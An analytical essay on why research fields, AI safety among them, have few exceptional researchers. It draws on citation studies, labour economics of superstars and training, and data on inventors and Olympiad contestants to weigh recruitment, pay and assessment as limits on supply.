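In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) studied competition for readers. They examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects and compared years when a field published few papers with years when it published many.

Chu and Evans expected large fields to change their leading ideas more slowly. Readers who cannot keep up rely on papers everybody knows, and authors learn to present their work as an extension of those papers. New ideas also keep one another from spreading, which Chu and Evans compare to grains dropped on a sandpile. If the grains fall slowly, one of them may set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but if they fall fast, many small slides interrupt one another and none spreads far.

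The citation data fit this account. When electrical and electronic engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations. At 100,000 papers a year, they received 16.7%, while the less cited half of papers fell from 43.7% of citations to just over 20%. The list of the 50 most cited papers also changed less from year to year in larger fields. Across subjects, the predicted rank correlation between successive lists was 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one with 100,000, where 1 would mean the order stayed the same.

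Chu and Evans also measured disruption. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without citing the work it built on, which suggests that it has replaced that work. The last row of the table is their percentages multiplied by the size of the field.

| Papers published in the field per year | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that disrupt more than they develop earlier work | 49% | 27% | 13% |
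| Papers in the top 5% for disruption | 8.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Number of papers in that top 5% | 88 | 360 | 600 |

So larger fields still produce more highly disruptive papers each year, but the return on each additional paper falls. A field with 100 times as many papers has about seven times as many highly disruptive ones, fewer than the ten times predicted by Price's square-root rule. The list of 50 leading papers is weaker evidence because its length is fixed, as is the length of the list of top 20 researchers.

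Large fields are often old, so age could explain some of the pattern. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, therefore compared each subject with itself over time and controlled for calendar year. In this comparison, a tenfold increase in papers was associated with a rise of 0.09 in the correlation between successive lists, about as much as 15 years of ageing. The rise in the simple comparison was about 0.25, so well over half of the apparent effect disappears. They acknowledge that they cannot directly rule out the possibility that a small field finds an unusually fruitful set of ideas and grows because of it.

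The study measures papers, so it doesn't directly show how many exceptional researchers a field has. If careers reward quantity, a field can publish many more papers without gaining any researchers. But the study does give a reason why E could rise in proportion to the pool while progress rises more slowly. AI safety is a small field on its own, but many of its papers compete for attention within artificial intelligence, which is among the ten largest subjects in the data.

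### Do alignment researchers add up?

People in AI safety have also argued that more researchers need not mean more progress. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment non-profit, has argued that alignment researchers do not "stack". In his deliberately crude model, every researcher with a vision for solving alignment would succeed, but only after 30 years on their own path. The solution then arrives 30 years after the first of them began, no matter how many others join later.

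The conclusion depends on all the paths being equally long. If they instead took between 10 and 50 years, with every length equally likely, one researcher would still need 30 years on average, but the quickest of three who started together would average 20 years and the quickest of nine would average 14.

One reply to Soares questioned the assumption that every path succeeds. If most directions fail and nobody knows which ones will until someone tries them, each additional researcher makes it more likely that somebody is on a good path. If each direction has a 2% chance of success, ten independent directions give an 18% chance that at least one works, and 100 give 87%. Soares seems to accept part of this, since he described the space of approaches as extremely broad and hoped that at least one person was onto something. They still disagree about how many people can pursue a direction of their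 own. Soares thinks few can. The person who replied thought that most people they had talked to had useful research intuitions, but that many felt they had to fit into somebody else's programme to get paid.

Neither side disputes that a larger pool contains more exceptional people. Soares's point is about what those people add, and it applies best to work that one person has to do from start to finish. It applies much less to testing models for dangerous abilities, where ten teams can examine ten models at once.

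John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, is concerned with how growth affects a field's average researcher. He argues that which ideas spread through a field depends mostly on its roughly median members, not its best ones, and calls this the *median researcher problem*. In his example, some scientists warned about poor statistical methods long before it became clear that many published findings could not be reproduced, but practice did not change because most of their colleagues did not understand the problem. A small community of unusually able people could therefore outperform a whole field, and most of its members would not notice.

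If Wentworth is right, recruitment could do harm even while it adds exceptional people. In the earlier example, adding 9,000 newcomers who average half a standard deviation lower gives the pool about two more exceptional researchers but makes its median researcher 0.45 standard deviations worse. Someone who thinks the best people set the direction of a field would still welcome that change.

He offered his evidence as only weakly favourable and said he relied mainly on watching how people decide which research to pass on. Several readers disagreed with him:

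- Some thought that famous researchers and heads of laboratories have far more influence than the median. Wentworth answered that a field shrugs when a famous person promotes something most members do not understand, and that popularity decides who becomes famous in the first place.
- One remembered a researcher who knew perfectly well that the work in their field had shaky foundations but saw no way to change how the game was played. On that account, the cause is incentives, and abler recruits would behave in the same way.
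- Another pointed out that median engineers can see whose machines work, so they copy the best engineers without needing to match them. The problem should then be worst where success is hard to see.

The last reply seems the most useful for AI safety, because parts of the field differ so much in how easily work can be judged. Anyone can check whether an attack gets past a model's safeguards, but it is far harder to judge whether a theory of how to align much more capable systems is on the right track. On incentives and crowding, Chu and Evans found that the same author becomes more likely to cite the most cited papers as the field grows, and that the field's current size matters much more than its size when the author entered. So at least part of the narrowing comes from existing researchers changing their behavior, not from an influx of weaker ones.

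A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers, made a related argument that researchers explore less as their field grows. The writer claimed that companies send their best people, rather than 10,000 employees, to solve a hard problem, and that large groups push their members to conform. The main example was the response to COVID-19, when far more countries and scientists could have tried something unusual than in any earlier pandemic, yet most governments adopted similar policies. The writer also said that promising new research agendas in AI safety had become rarer over five years of growth, and that leading researchers complained that newcomers were making their working environment worse.

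The opponent agreed that 10,000 people in one organisation would be unwieldy, but had in mind hundreds of separate groups, and compared them to startups, which do not usually make an economy less inventive as they multiply. They also thought it would be surprising if the roughly 150 researchers then in the field happened to be the ideal number, and pointed to a rapid increase in research groups. The proponent replied that nearly all of these groups were working on agendas at least five years old, and that alignment has no equivalent of profit, which eventually shows which startups were right.

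Neither of them had a count of agendas adjusted for age, and a young field may look more original than an old one for reasons unrelated to its size. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* found that small teams of early-career researchers from varied backgrounds dominate a field's early stages. People who arrive early also get more credit for their work. *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication* (2008) concludes that, in some areas, writing the first paper is a better way to get citations than writing the best one. An early agenda has also had time to gain followers, while an equally promising recent one may still look like a minor variation on it.

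Another explanation in the exchange does not require growth itself to be harmful. Newcomers may join existing agendas because they need mentors, who already have agendas. If the same few people chose the newcomers' projects, a field could grow tenfold and explore hardly any more widely, however able its recruits were.

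## When does the return on investment limit supply instead?

A research field can have few exceptional researchers even when plenty of people have heard of it and would like to work in it, if the return on years of training is too low for them or for anyone who might sponsor them. In *Superstars & Mediocrities*, a set of lecture slides for economics students at MIT, Autor (2026) asks how much of the scarcity of talent is intrinsic and how much comes from a failure to discover it.

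### Who spends years on a skill

A person has reason to spend years learning to do research if

p × V > C + K.

Here p is the chance that the training leads to a post, and V is how much more the person values that post than the career they would otherwise have. V includes money, interesting work and the belief that the work matters. C is the pay given up during training, and K is the compensation the person would want for the risk of not getting a post.

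Suppose a software engineer would give up $100,000 a year for three years to train, would want another $75,000 to accept the risk, and values a research post at $1.5 million more than staying in software. The training is worthwhile only if the chance of getting a post is above $375,000/$1,500,000, or 25%.

Now suppose that there are 100 posts and that everyone who might train is in the engineer's position. If 400 people train, each has a 25% chance. If a recruitment campaign brings in another 400, the chance falls to 12.5%, and people have reason to give up until about 400 remain. With M posts, the number of people who train settles at

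M × V / (C + K).

The return on training therefore determines the size of the pool, and a campaign that only tells people the field exists has no lasting effect. A campaign that convinces people the work is important can enlarge the pool, because it raises V. If V doubled, 800 people would train for the same 100 posts. Real people know their chances much less well than this calculation assumes, and enthusiasts may stay when the odds are poor.

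Some people may be more likely to give up than others. If employers can recognise ability, able people have a better chance than the rest, so the number of other applicants needn't deter them. But if employers can't, everyone has about the same 25% chance, and someone who would forgo $200,000 a year instead of $100,000 needs a 45% chance for training to be worthwhile. Poor hiring then turns away able people who have trained and discourages others from training at all.

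### Why small differences in skill can pay so much

In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen explained how rewards can differ far more than skill. For this to happen, customers must prefer one excellent performance to several mediocre ones, and the performer must be able to serve a large audience with little more effort than a small one. A singer who is 10% better than a rival might then charge 10% more for each recording and sell three times as many, earning 3.3 times as much.

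In *Stardom and Talent*, Adler argues instead that stars are often no more talented than artists who earn far less, and that audiences concentrate on a few artists because they need a common culture. If he is right, a very high salary is weak evidence that the skill behind it is rare.

Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1991), in *The Allocation of Talent*, used Rosen's reasoning to explain which occupations the most able people choose. In their model, an entrepreneur with ability A hires workers and earns

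profit = s × A × F(H) − w × H,

where s is the state of technology, H is the total ability of the workers, w is their wage and F(H) describes how output grows with the workforce. Ability multiplies the whole output of the firm but doesn't raise its wage bill, so profit rises more than in proportion to ability. More able entrepreneurs also run larger firms, which increases the effect.

The strength of this effect depends on how quickly returns diminish as the firm grows. If F(H) = H^β and each entrepreneur chooses the most profitable firm size, profit is proportional to A^(1/(1−β)). Someone with 10% more ability then earns 21% more if β is 0.5, 46% more if it is 0.75, and 159% more if it is 0.9. People with general ability therefore have reason to go where they can apply it on the largest scale. For example, an inventor can put an idea into a product that sells everywhere, whereas a surgeon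 can operate for at most 16 hours a day.

Murphy and colleagues argue that an occupation also attracts talent when its market is large and when able people can keep more of the value they create. An all-round athlete would rather be the tenth-best tennis player than the best volleyball player, since far fewer people pay to watch volleyball. Teams that do not credit individuals put off the best people, as do employers who pay everyone about the same. Murphy and colleagues suggest that the car industry attracted enormous talent in its early years because people could start their own firms, and that it attracts less now because large teams make individual contributions hard to see.

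Research has the scale that Rosen's argument needs, because thousands of people can use one good method. But the researcher who invents the method usually earns little of its value. By this reasoning, a research field loses general talent to any occupation where the same person can work at a large scale and keep the proceeds, even if their research would be worth more to everyone else.

Nothing ensures that talented people work where they would do the most good. In a two-industry version of the model, each industry's progress depends on its best entrepreneur. The second most able person would do more good by leading the weaker industry but earns more as one of many in the stronger one, so the most able people crowd into the same industry. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that able people may gain from working near one another, but they see no reason for the market to produce the right amount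 of crowding. They report that countries with more engineering students grow faster and countries with more law students grow more slowly. That fits the theory, but growth may itself draw students into engineering.

### Rewards for the wrong skill

A generous reward can still fail to produce the researchers a field needs if it goes to the wrong kind of work. *Stagnation and Scientific Incentives* (Bhattacharya and Packalen, 2020) argues that this has happened across science as universities and funders have come to judge people by their citations.

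They divide the life of a successful idea into exploration, breakthrough and incremental advance. During exploration, a few scientists try the idea in different settings and mostly find out where it fails. They publish little of this work, and what they publish is rarely cited. Once the idea works, many more scientists take it up, and even minor additions are cited by others in the area. Scientists who want citations therefore have reason to work on established ideas.

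The history of the gene-editing technique CRISPR shows the difficulty. In 1987, biologists first noticed the repeated DNA sequences behind it, and dozens of scientists spent the next 20 years finding out where they occur and what cells use them for. In 2007, the people Bhattacharya and Packalen describe as the likely Nobel winners had not yet started working on CRISPR. As late as 2012, leading journals rejected papers that scientists now consider key advances.

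Citation-based rewards may also affect who becomes a scientist. Bhattacharya and Packalen expect these rewards to deter people who like risky work that few others are doing, and expect people who fit in more easily with prevailing norms to replace them. V then falls for the first group and rises for the second. The pool could grow, and many of its members could become very skilled, while the field got fewer people able to start a new line of research.

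Their paper, which has not been peer reviewed, does not establish that citations caused a slowdown in science. In the CRISPR story, scientists went ahead with exploration even though it earned few citations, and nobody can count the projects that scientists abandoned for lack of reward. Other researchers think good ideas have become harder to find, and Chu and Evans's explanation, that large fields crowd out new ideas, does not depend on any change in how institutions reward scientists. It is easier to accept the narrower claim that a measure giving little credit for early exploration makes exploration a worse career choice.

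### Why employers try too few newcomers

Terviö's *Superstars and Mediocrities* (2009) examines the employer's side. It assumes that talent for a particular industry shows only on the job and is then visible to every employer. If workers also cannot commit to staying with the employer who discovered them, and cannot afford to pay for their own trial, employers compete too hard for people with a track record and try too few people without one.

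Suppose each employer has one research post. Newcomers produce anything from 0 to 100 points of research a year, with every level equally likely, so the average is 50. One year on the job reveals a person's level, after which they can work for eight more.

1. An employer can hire a researcher who is known to produce 60 points, or a newcomer. The newcomer will produce ten points less in the first year, on average.
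2. The newcomer also has a 40% chance of being better than 60, and in that case will be better by 20 points on average. Over the following eight years this chance is worth 0.4 × 20 × 8 = 64 points. If the employer can go back to someone who produces 60 when the trial fails, trying the newcomer is worth 64 − 10 = 54 points to the field.
3. The employer gets almost none of those 54 points. If the newcomer turns out to produce 95, rival employers make offers, and the newcomer's pay rises until it has absorbed the advantage over hiring somebody untested.
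4. The employer therefore compares only this year's output, and prefers anyone known to produce more than 50. Competition among employers even gives the researcher who produces 60 a higher salary than a newcomer gets.

The field would do best to keep only people who produce more than 75. At that threshold, a newcomer's expected first-year shortfall is 25 points, which equals the value of the chance of finding someone better.

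| Per 100 posts | Employers keep everyone above 50 | Employers keep only those above 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts held by newcomers | 20 | 33 |
| Average output | 70 | 75 |
| Proven researchers above 90 | 16 | 27 |

If "exceptional" means producing more than 90, the stricter rule gives the field two-thirds more proven exceptional researchers in the same number of posts. It requires only 13 more newcomers a year, and a field that already rejects many applicants has them. Competent researchers who produce between 50 and 75 limit the supply by holding posts in which employers could have tested somebody new.

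The size of this failure depends on how quickly talent shows. If a trial takes five years and a successful researcher then works for another 15, the best rule, keeping people above 67, would raise the number of proven exceptional researchers only from 12 to 15. So if exceptional research skill takes five years or more to show, the scarcity is due less to employers' preference for experience and more to the expense of long trials.

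*The Survival of Mediocre Superstars in the Labor Market* (Peeters, Szymanski and Terviö, 2022) looked for this pattern among football managers, whose results are public. It used four decades of data to estimate each experienced manager's ability, judged by his record when a new club hired him. More than a fifth of these hires were worse than the average recent novice, and about 40% were below the minimum standard that would have maximised average ability in the long run.

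The simple example can't explain that fifth, because in it no employer would hire somebody known to be worse than the average newcomer. Peeters and colleagues argue that employers who are short of cash have strong incentives to choose experienced people of low ability over novices who might turn out much better. A small research group with one year of funding could be in the same position. The overall loss among managers was modest, since replacing all the mediocre hires with novices would have raised average ability by 0.1 standard deviations.

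A philanthropic funder has reason to pay for trials of researchers even when no single employer would. If a researcher it discovered moves to another group in the same field, the first employer loses, but the funder still gets the research it wanted. The funder loses its investment only if the researcher leaves the field.

### Who pays for training

The employers in Terviö's model discover talent that already exists, but a similar problem arises if they have to create it. In *Investment in Human Capital*, Becker (1962) distinguished training useful only at the firm that provides it from *general training*, which is equally useful elsewhere. For instance, a doctor trained at one hospital can use the skill at any other.

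General training makes a worker more valuable to every employer. In a competitive labour market, the worker's later wage then rises by as much as their output, because other employers would offer that much. The firm that provided the training gains nothing from it, so it will provide training only if the trainee pays. Trainees usually pay by accepting a lower wage,

wage during training = value of the trainee's work − cost of the training.

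If a trainee's work is worth $60,000 a year and the firm spends $45,000 on training, the wage is $15,000. Becker concluded that trainees bear the whole cost and receive the whole return. If they can afford this, they have reason to buy the right amount of training, and nobody needs to subsidise it. Many cannot afford it, because lenders are reluctant to lend against future earnings. So a talented person without savings may miss out on training that would easily repay its cost.

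Most research skills are general in Becker's sense, since a person who learns to design a good experiment in one group can do so in another. By his argument, we should expect research groups to leave newcomers to pay for their own training, and newcomers do this when they spend years building their résumés without pay.

Yet employers do sometimes pay for general training. *Beyond Becker* (Acemoglu and Pischke, 1999) begins with German apprenticeships, which teach largely general skills because they follow a prescribed curriculum and end with an external examination. In 1991 an apprentice cost the average firm about 18,000 marks a year more than the apprentice's work was worth, or about 6,000 excluding the cost of staff who trained apprentices only part of the time. Both figures assume that skilled workers produce no more than they earn. When Acemoglu and Pischke instead assumed that skilled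 workers produce twice what they earn, and again excluded the part-time trainers, the average firm made a net gain, but firms with more than 500 employees still lost about 7,500 marks a year on each apprentice.

Agencies that supply temporary office workers in the United States also teach typing and computer skills to anyone willing to learn. They pay all the monetary costs and do not require trainees to work for them afterwards. Becker's account still fits some careers well. Securities brokers, for example, many of whom have business degrees, work for close to the minimum wage until they qualify.

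*The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training*, by Acemoglu and Pischke, explains why a firm may pay to teach skills that are useful everywhere. Changing jobs takes effort, and minimum wages and union agreements reduce differences in pay, so training can raise a worker's output by more than it raises the worker's wage. For the employer, this makes a general skill partly specific to the firm. If training costs $60,000 and raises output by $50,000 a year but the wage by only $30,000, an employer who pays for it gains $20,000 a year and recovers the cost in three years.

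Employers may still pay for too little training. In the same example, if the worker leaves after two years, the employer loses $20,000 even though the training was a good investment overall. Acemoglu (1997) showed in *Training and Innovation in an Imperfect Labour Market* that when changing jobs is difficult, future employers get part of the gain, so total investment in general skills is too low.

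He also found that the same labour market can settle into more than one state. Workers are more willing to accept low pay during training if they expect many firms to innovate and to pay well for skill later. A research field could get stuck in the worse state, where few people train because there are few organisations to join, and few founders start organisations because they would find nobody to hire. Funding either side could get the field out of that state, but a recruitment drive would not if it left people's expectations about jobs unchanged.

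### What a discovery costs

Suppose that one in every 100 entrants to a field is exceptional, that nobody can tell which one, and that a trial of five years settles the question. Each year of a trial costs $150,000 in salary, computing and supervision. These figures are invented, but the five years come from the LessWrong exchange. Trying all 100 people then costs

100 × 5 × $150,000 = $75 million

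for each exceptional researcher discovered.

A funder could instead evaluate everyone after two years and keep funding only the 20 who seem best. The first two years would cost $30 million and the remaining three $9 million, for a total of $39 million. If the exceptional person has a 30% chance of being among the 80 dropped, the funder would need about 1.4 rounds (1/0.7) on average to find one, at a cost of about $56 million.

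The saving from early selection depends on how well the funder can judge people after two years. Selecting early costs less than giving everyone a full trial as long as the chance of dropping the exceptional person is below 48%. If the funder learned nothing in two years, it would keep that person only one time in five, and discovering an exceptional person would cost $195 million.

On a fixed budget, a larger pool helps only if the funder can use the extra choice to start with better people. Otherwise, a funder with $7.5 million a year makes one discovery every ten years with full trials, or one every seven and a half years with early selection, whether the people in the trials come from 100 applicants or 10,000. If a cheap test before the trials raised the share of exceptional people in them from one in 100 to one in 50, the cost of a discovery would halve.

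The full $75 million overstates the cost of finding one exceptional researcher, since the other 99 people also do research. If the work of all 100 during the trial is worth an average of $100,000 per person per year, the net cost is $25 million. A field can therefore afford to search far more widely for exceptional researchers when ordinary researchers also do useful work than when only the best contribute.

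### Joining the two models

The pool model was E = N × q, where q is the share of entrants who become exceptional researchers. We can now split q into the steps that an entrant has to complete:

E = N × a × i × r × s.

Of the N entrants, a is the share who can become exceptional. Of those people, i is the share who invest enough years, r is the share whom somebody recognises and supports, and s is the share who stay in the field.

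Suppose that 1,000 people enter the field and 2% of them are able enough, which makes 20. If half of the 20 invest the years, an employer or funder recognises 40% of those, and three-quarters of those stay, the field has three exceptional researchers. Doubling any one factor doubles the result, but some factors can rise much further than others. Keeping everyone would raise the total only from three to four, while recognising everyone would raise it to 7.5. If all three of the later steps worked perfectly, the field would have 20 exceptional researchers with no extra entrants.

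Multiplying the factors in this way is correct only if the shares stay the same as N grows. If the number of mentors or posts is fixed, the share of able people who get a place must fall once places run out. More applicants then help only by giving selectors a better choice of candidates.

How much that helps depends on how accurately employers judge skill. Suppose employers fill 100 posts with the applicants who score highest on an assessment, and "exceptional" again means at least three standard deviations above the average applicant. The table gives the expected number of exceptional people among the 100 for different correlations between assessment scores and true skill.

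| Applicants | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 | Perfect assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.89 | 1.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 2.9 | 13.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.14 | 0.89 | 6.7 | about 100 |

With a perfect assessment, the pool model holds until exceptional people fill every post. With a correlation of 0.5, increasing applicants from 1,000 to 10,000 multiplies the number of exceptional people hired by 3.3 instead of ten, and increasing them to 100,000 multiplies it by another 2.3. If the assessment is useless, the number of applicants makes no difference. So when the number of posts is fixed, better assessment makes wider recruitment more valuable, and vice versa. Raising the correlation from 0.2 to 0.5 adds about half an exceptional person with 1,000 applicants and nearly six with 100,000.

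### How to tell the limits apart

If a field has too few capable entrants, employers compete for anyone who can do the work, and pay rises for newcomers as well as proven researchers. But if employers are reluctant to try newcomers, they compete only for people with a track record, and a large pay gap opens between the two groups.

Pay for newcomers also stays low if the number of places is fixed. Murphy and colleagues considered an industry with a fixed number of firms. People bid for the chance to run one, the most able bid the most, and the owners of the firms collect much of the gain. In a research field, mentors and established groups control the scarce places, and newcomers may bid for them by accepting small stipends or working unpaid.

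| What limits supply | Pay | Rejections | The next person to apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few people try to enter, though posts pay well | High for newcomers and proven researchers | Mostly people who cannot do the work | Gets a post if capable |
| Training does not repay the trainee | Low compared with able people's other options | Few, because few apply | Often has unusual conviction or few alternatives |
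| Employers try too few newcomers | High for proven researchers, much lower for newcomers | Many, including people as promising as those hired | May be a better bet than a mediocre veteran |
| Posts or mentors are fixed | Low for newcomers | Rise with every extra applicant | Gets in only by displacing someone slightly weaker |

A high rejection rate alone fits three of the four rows. An employer that rejects 98% of applicants might have mostly unsuitable applicants, too few places, or a reluctance to take a chance on people. Pay is a more useful sign in ordinary industries than in charities, where salaries partly reflect what donors think is proper. AI safety has both charities and very large companies, so average pay across the field could easily mislead.

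Tracking rejected applicants would be more informative. If the pool is the limit, applicants who narrowly missed a post should later do clearly worse research than those who narrowly got one, even when given the same support. If places are the limit, the two groups should do about equally well. If employers overvalue experience, the newcomers they rejected should on average do better than the weakest of the experienced people they hired instead. The football study by Peeters and colleagues is only indirect evidence on this, because it covers only novices whom clubs hired.

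## Do money, posts or early contact with research bring more able people into science?

Higher pay and wider awareness should both bring more people into research, but they may bring in different people. *Do Tax Cuts Produce More Einsteins?* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) compares the two for American inventors. It uses federal tax returns linked to patent applications and grants from 1996 to 2014, which give the incomes of about 1.2 million people. In its model of who becomes an inventor, more contact with invention in childhood has a much larger effect than lower taxes, though this depends heavily on what the model assumes about pay.

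### Who becomes an inventor

*Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), a companion paper by the same five economists, found that ability alone does not lead children to become inventors. According to a summary by the research group Opportunity Insights, low-income pupils who score in the top 5% in mathematics in third grade, at about age eight, are no more likely to become inventors than below-average pupils from affluent families. Children from the richest 1% of families are ten times as likely to become inventors as those from families below the median income.

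To test whether contact with inventors or better schools explains this, Bell and colleagues looked in a companion paper at what people invented. Children who grow up in a family or neighbourhood with many inventors in one class of technology are more likely to patent in that same class. Girls are more likely to do so if many local women invent in it, but the number of local men makes no difference. A good school would presumably help with inventions of every kind, so Bell and colleagues conclude that information or role models must explain the pattern.

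Moving a child from a metropolitan area at the 25th percentile for inventors per head to one at the 75th would raise the child's chance of becoming an inventor by an estimated 37%, for example from 2 in 1,000 to about 2.7 in 1,000. This effect is substantial but much smaller than the gap between rich and poor. The companion paper also calculates that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from low-income families invented at the same rate as white men from high-income families. That figure measures unused talent, and no known programme could recover all of it.

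Few people from these groups become inventors, but those who do are about as good as other inventors, judging by their citations and incomes. Bell and colleagues take this as further evidence that early contact matters. If the obstacle were one that only the ablest people found worth overcoming, the inventors from these groups would be better than average. They should be typical if the obstacle is that most people never consider the career. But a barrier that stops people regardless of ability, such as having parents who cannot pay for college, would produce the same pattern.

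### Why money does little in the model

In the model, people become inventors only if they have had contact with invention and expect to be better off inventing than in another job. The other job pays everyone the same wage, while an inventor's pay is proportional to the value of their inventions. Ability follows a power law with exponent β. Let λ be the share of people who have had contact with invention, and R the share of their earnings that inventors keep after tax. If people know their own ability when they choose a career, then

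number of inventors ∝ λ × R^β,

total innovation ∝ λ × R^(β−1),

where total innovation counts each inventor by the value of their work.

The second exponent is smaller because the people drawn in by an increase in the reward are all less able than the existing inventors. The increase lowers the ability someone needs for inventing to be a better choice than the other job, so the new entrants are people who had just fallen short. The most able people were already inventors, because inventing paid them many times what they could earn elsewhere. The tax records make this plausible. Between the ages of 40 and 50, the median inventor earned $114,000 a year, while inventors with patents in the top 1% for citations earned more than $1 million on average.

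Bell and colleagues estimated from inventors' incomes that β is 1.26. At that value, a 40% tax on inventors' earnings would reduce the number of inventors by 48% but total innovation by only 12.5%.

That exponent may understate the effect of money. Under a power law with β = 1.26, the top 1% of inventors would receive about 39% of all inventors' income, but in the tax records they receive 22%. An exponent of about 1.5 matches the records better. The table shows what the model predicts for each exponent if the reward doubles and if contact with invention doubles. The last column counts inventors above a fixed standard, set well above the ability at which people enter.

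| Change | Number of inventors | Total innovation | Exceptional inventors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward doubles, β = 1.26 | 2.4 times | 1.2 times | No change |
| Reward doubles, β = 1.5 | 2.8 times | 1.4 times | No change |
| Contact with invention doubles | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |

Doubling contact with invention doubles the number of inventors, including exceptional ones, because the model assumes that the people newly reached are as able as those already reached. This is the pool model, E = N × q, with q unchanged. A higher reward adds no exceptional inventors, because in the model every exceptional person who has had contact with invention is already an inventor.

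### What would make money matter more

The model's other job pays everyone the same, regardless of ability. If able people also have better alternatives, as Murphy and colleagues expected, the result can reverse. Suppose research pays everyone $150,000, and people could earn $50,000 times their ability elsewhere. If they care only about pay, only people with an ability below three choose research. If research pay doubles to $300,000, people with abilities between three and six join, all of them abler than the existing researchers. So money does little for the supply of exceptional people in fields where pay already rises steeply with ability, but it could do a great deal in fields where everyone earns about the same.

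The model also assumes that pay and returns don't fall as more people enter, which is wrong for a field with a fixed number of posts. Its assumption that contact with research is unrelated to ability is safer for young children than for adults. That assumption rests partly on similar early test scores across income groups, but low-income pupils fall steadily behind, and by eighth grade differences in test scores explain half of the gap in invention by family income. Much of the difference in skill may therefore have formed before a programme first reaches people at 22.

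People choosing a career also can't know how well they will do. Inventors tend to make their most cited inventions around the age of 40, long after that choice. Bell and colleagues therefore ran a second version of their model, in which luck accounts for 90% of the inequality in inventors' earnings. In this version, a 40% tax reduces total innovation by 70.5% if people are indifferent to risk. If people are averse to risk, so that each doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction, the reported reduction is 9.4%, because someone who might make $10 million from an invention would hardly be put off by the prospect of making $9 million instead.

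The 9.4% figure does not seem to follow from the model's own equations. The model's tax takes the same percentage of every outcome, so it raises the ability a person needs for inventing to be worthwhile by the same factor whether they have this kind of risk aversion or are indifferent to risk. In Bell and colleagues' formula for total innovation, attitudes to risk affect only a constant multiplier, which does not change the percentage by which the tax reduces innovation. If that is right, the reduction should be about 70% with or without risk aversion, and money matters a great deal when people cannot foresee their own success.

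Their explanation does work for a tax that falls only on the very highest incomes. It also implies, though Bell and colleagues do not discuss this, that a funder that wants to attract cautious people gets far more for its money by improving the ordinary outcome than by adding to the rewards of stars. Suppose an inventor has a 10% chance of earning $10 million and a 90% chance of earning $50,000. For a risk-averse person of the kind in the model, an extra $590 in the bad outcome makes up for losing $1 million of the prize. On average, the lost prize is worth $100,000, while the extra pay costs about $530.

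Bell and colleagues say that their policy conclusions are predictions from a simplified model and that they have no direct evidence for them. They also leave out the effects of money on how hard inventors work, where they live and what their employers do. Their data are good evidence that many able people never consider invention. Their claim that money would not attract the best people is less well supported, and should not be applied to a field with a different pay structure.

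### Teenagers who had already shown their ability

The International Mathematical Olympiad lets researchers study people who need no introduction to mathematics. Each country sends up to six secondary-school students, who all attempt the same six problems. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed all 4,710 people who took part from 1981 to 2000 and compared the later careers of contestants from richer and poorer countries who had the same score.

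The score is a useful measure of ability for this purpose. Each additional point out of 42 was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of earning a mathematics PhD and 2.6% more publications, and points on the hardest problems were more predictive than points on easier ones. Gold medallists were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as people with a PhD from a top-ten department. That ratio is uncertain because only about nine contestants (0.2%) won the medal.

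Among contestants with equal scores, those from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to get a mathematics PhD than those from high-income countries. Only 22% of all contestants got one, so this is a large difference. Agarwal and Gaule also report that contestants from low-income countries produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations. These figures seem to be coefficients from regressions on a logarithmic scale, which overstate large decreases when read as percentages. The actual decreases would be about 29% and 43%.

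These contestants had already found mathematics, and their countries had identified them as exceptionally able. The loss therefore came later, when they had to decide whether to train for years, find someone to support them and stay in the field. That suggests a problem with the return on investing in them. Agarwal and Gaule point to weak universities at home, which make academic careers less attractive, and to a lack of money, which may push people into careers that pay sooner.

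But the cause is uncertain. Contestants in poorer countries may care less about mathematics for its own sake and compete to get into a good university. They may also train harder for the Olympiad, so that an equal score reflects less underlying ability, although training camps and materials are presumably better in rich countries. Medallists from poorer countries were no more likely than those from rich countries to work in other academic subjects or in visible industry jobs, so we don't know what many of them did instead.

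More talent may be lost before the Olympiad than after it. High-income countries had about 15% of the world's population but 64% of the gold medallists, roughly ten times as many per head as the rest of the world. The limit of six contestants per country exaggerates this gap, because it restricts populous countries such as China and India. Even so, the gap is much larger than the difference in publications between contestants with equal scores. Reaching children who never get to a competition could therefore add more exceptional mathematicians than supporting known contestants, but finding them would be harder and probably more expensive.

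### When research money becomes higher pay

Governments that want more research usually fund research projects rather than training researchers. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, argued that if the number of scientists is fixed, this spending may raise scientists' pay without producing more research.

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, looked for this effect in American survey data on wages. Most research spending goes on salaries, so even a modest pay rise can absorb much of a budget increase. He found that government research spending raised scientists' wages significantly, above all in occupations close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. The column *rerouting the pork barrel* points out that, in his results, pay also rose for mechanical,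 metallurgical and electrical engineers, but not for mining, civil, industrial or chemical engineers, who did little defence work. A general boom in engineering should have raised pay for both groups.

Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of how much research such policies produce may be 30–50% too high. A programme that appeared to buy 100 additional researcher-years would then have bought only 67 to 77, and the rest of the money would have gone to people already doing research. Companies without government contracts also had to pay more for scientists, so some of the additional government research displaced private research.

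This happens because the supply of scientists is *inelastic*, meaning that it grows by a much smaller percentage than pay does. Supply can hardly respond more in the short run, because a lawyer cannot become an electrical engineer within a year. Over time, higher pay may persuade more students to train. Suppose a field of 3,000 people hires 100 a year for 30-year careers, and higher pay raises the number who train to 130 a year. If training takes five years, the field is no larger after five years, 5% larger after ten and 30% larger after 35. Someone who measured the response over the first ten years would see only a sixth of the eventual growth.

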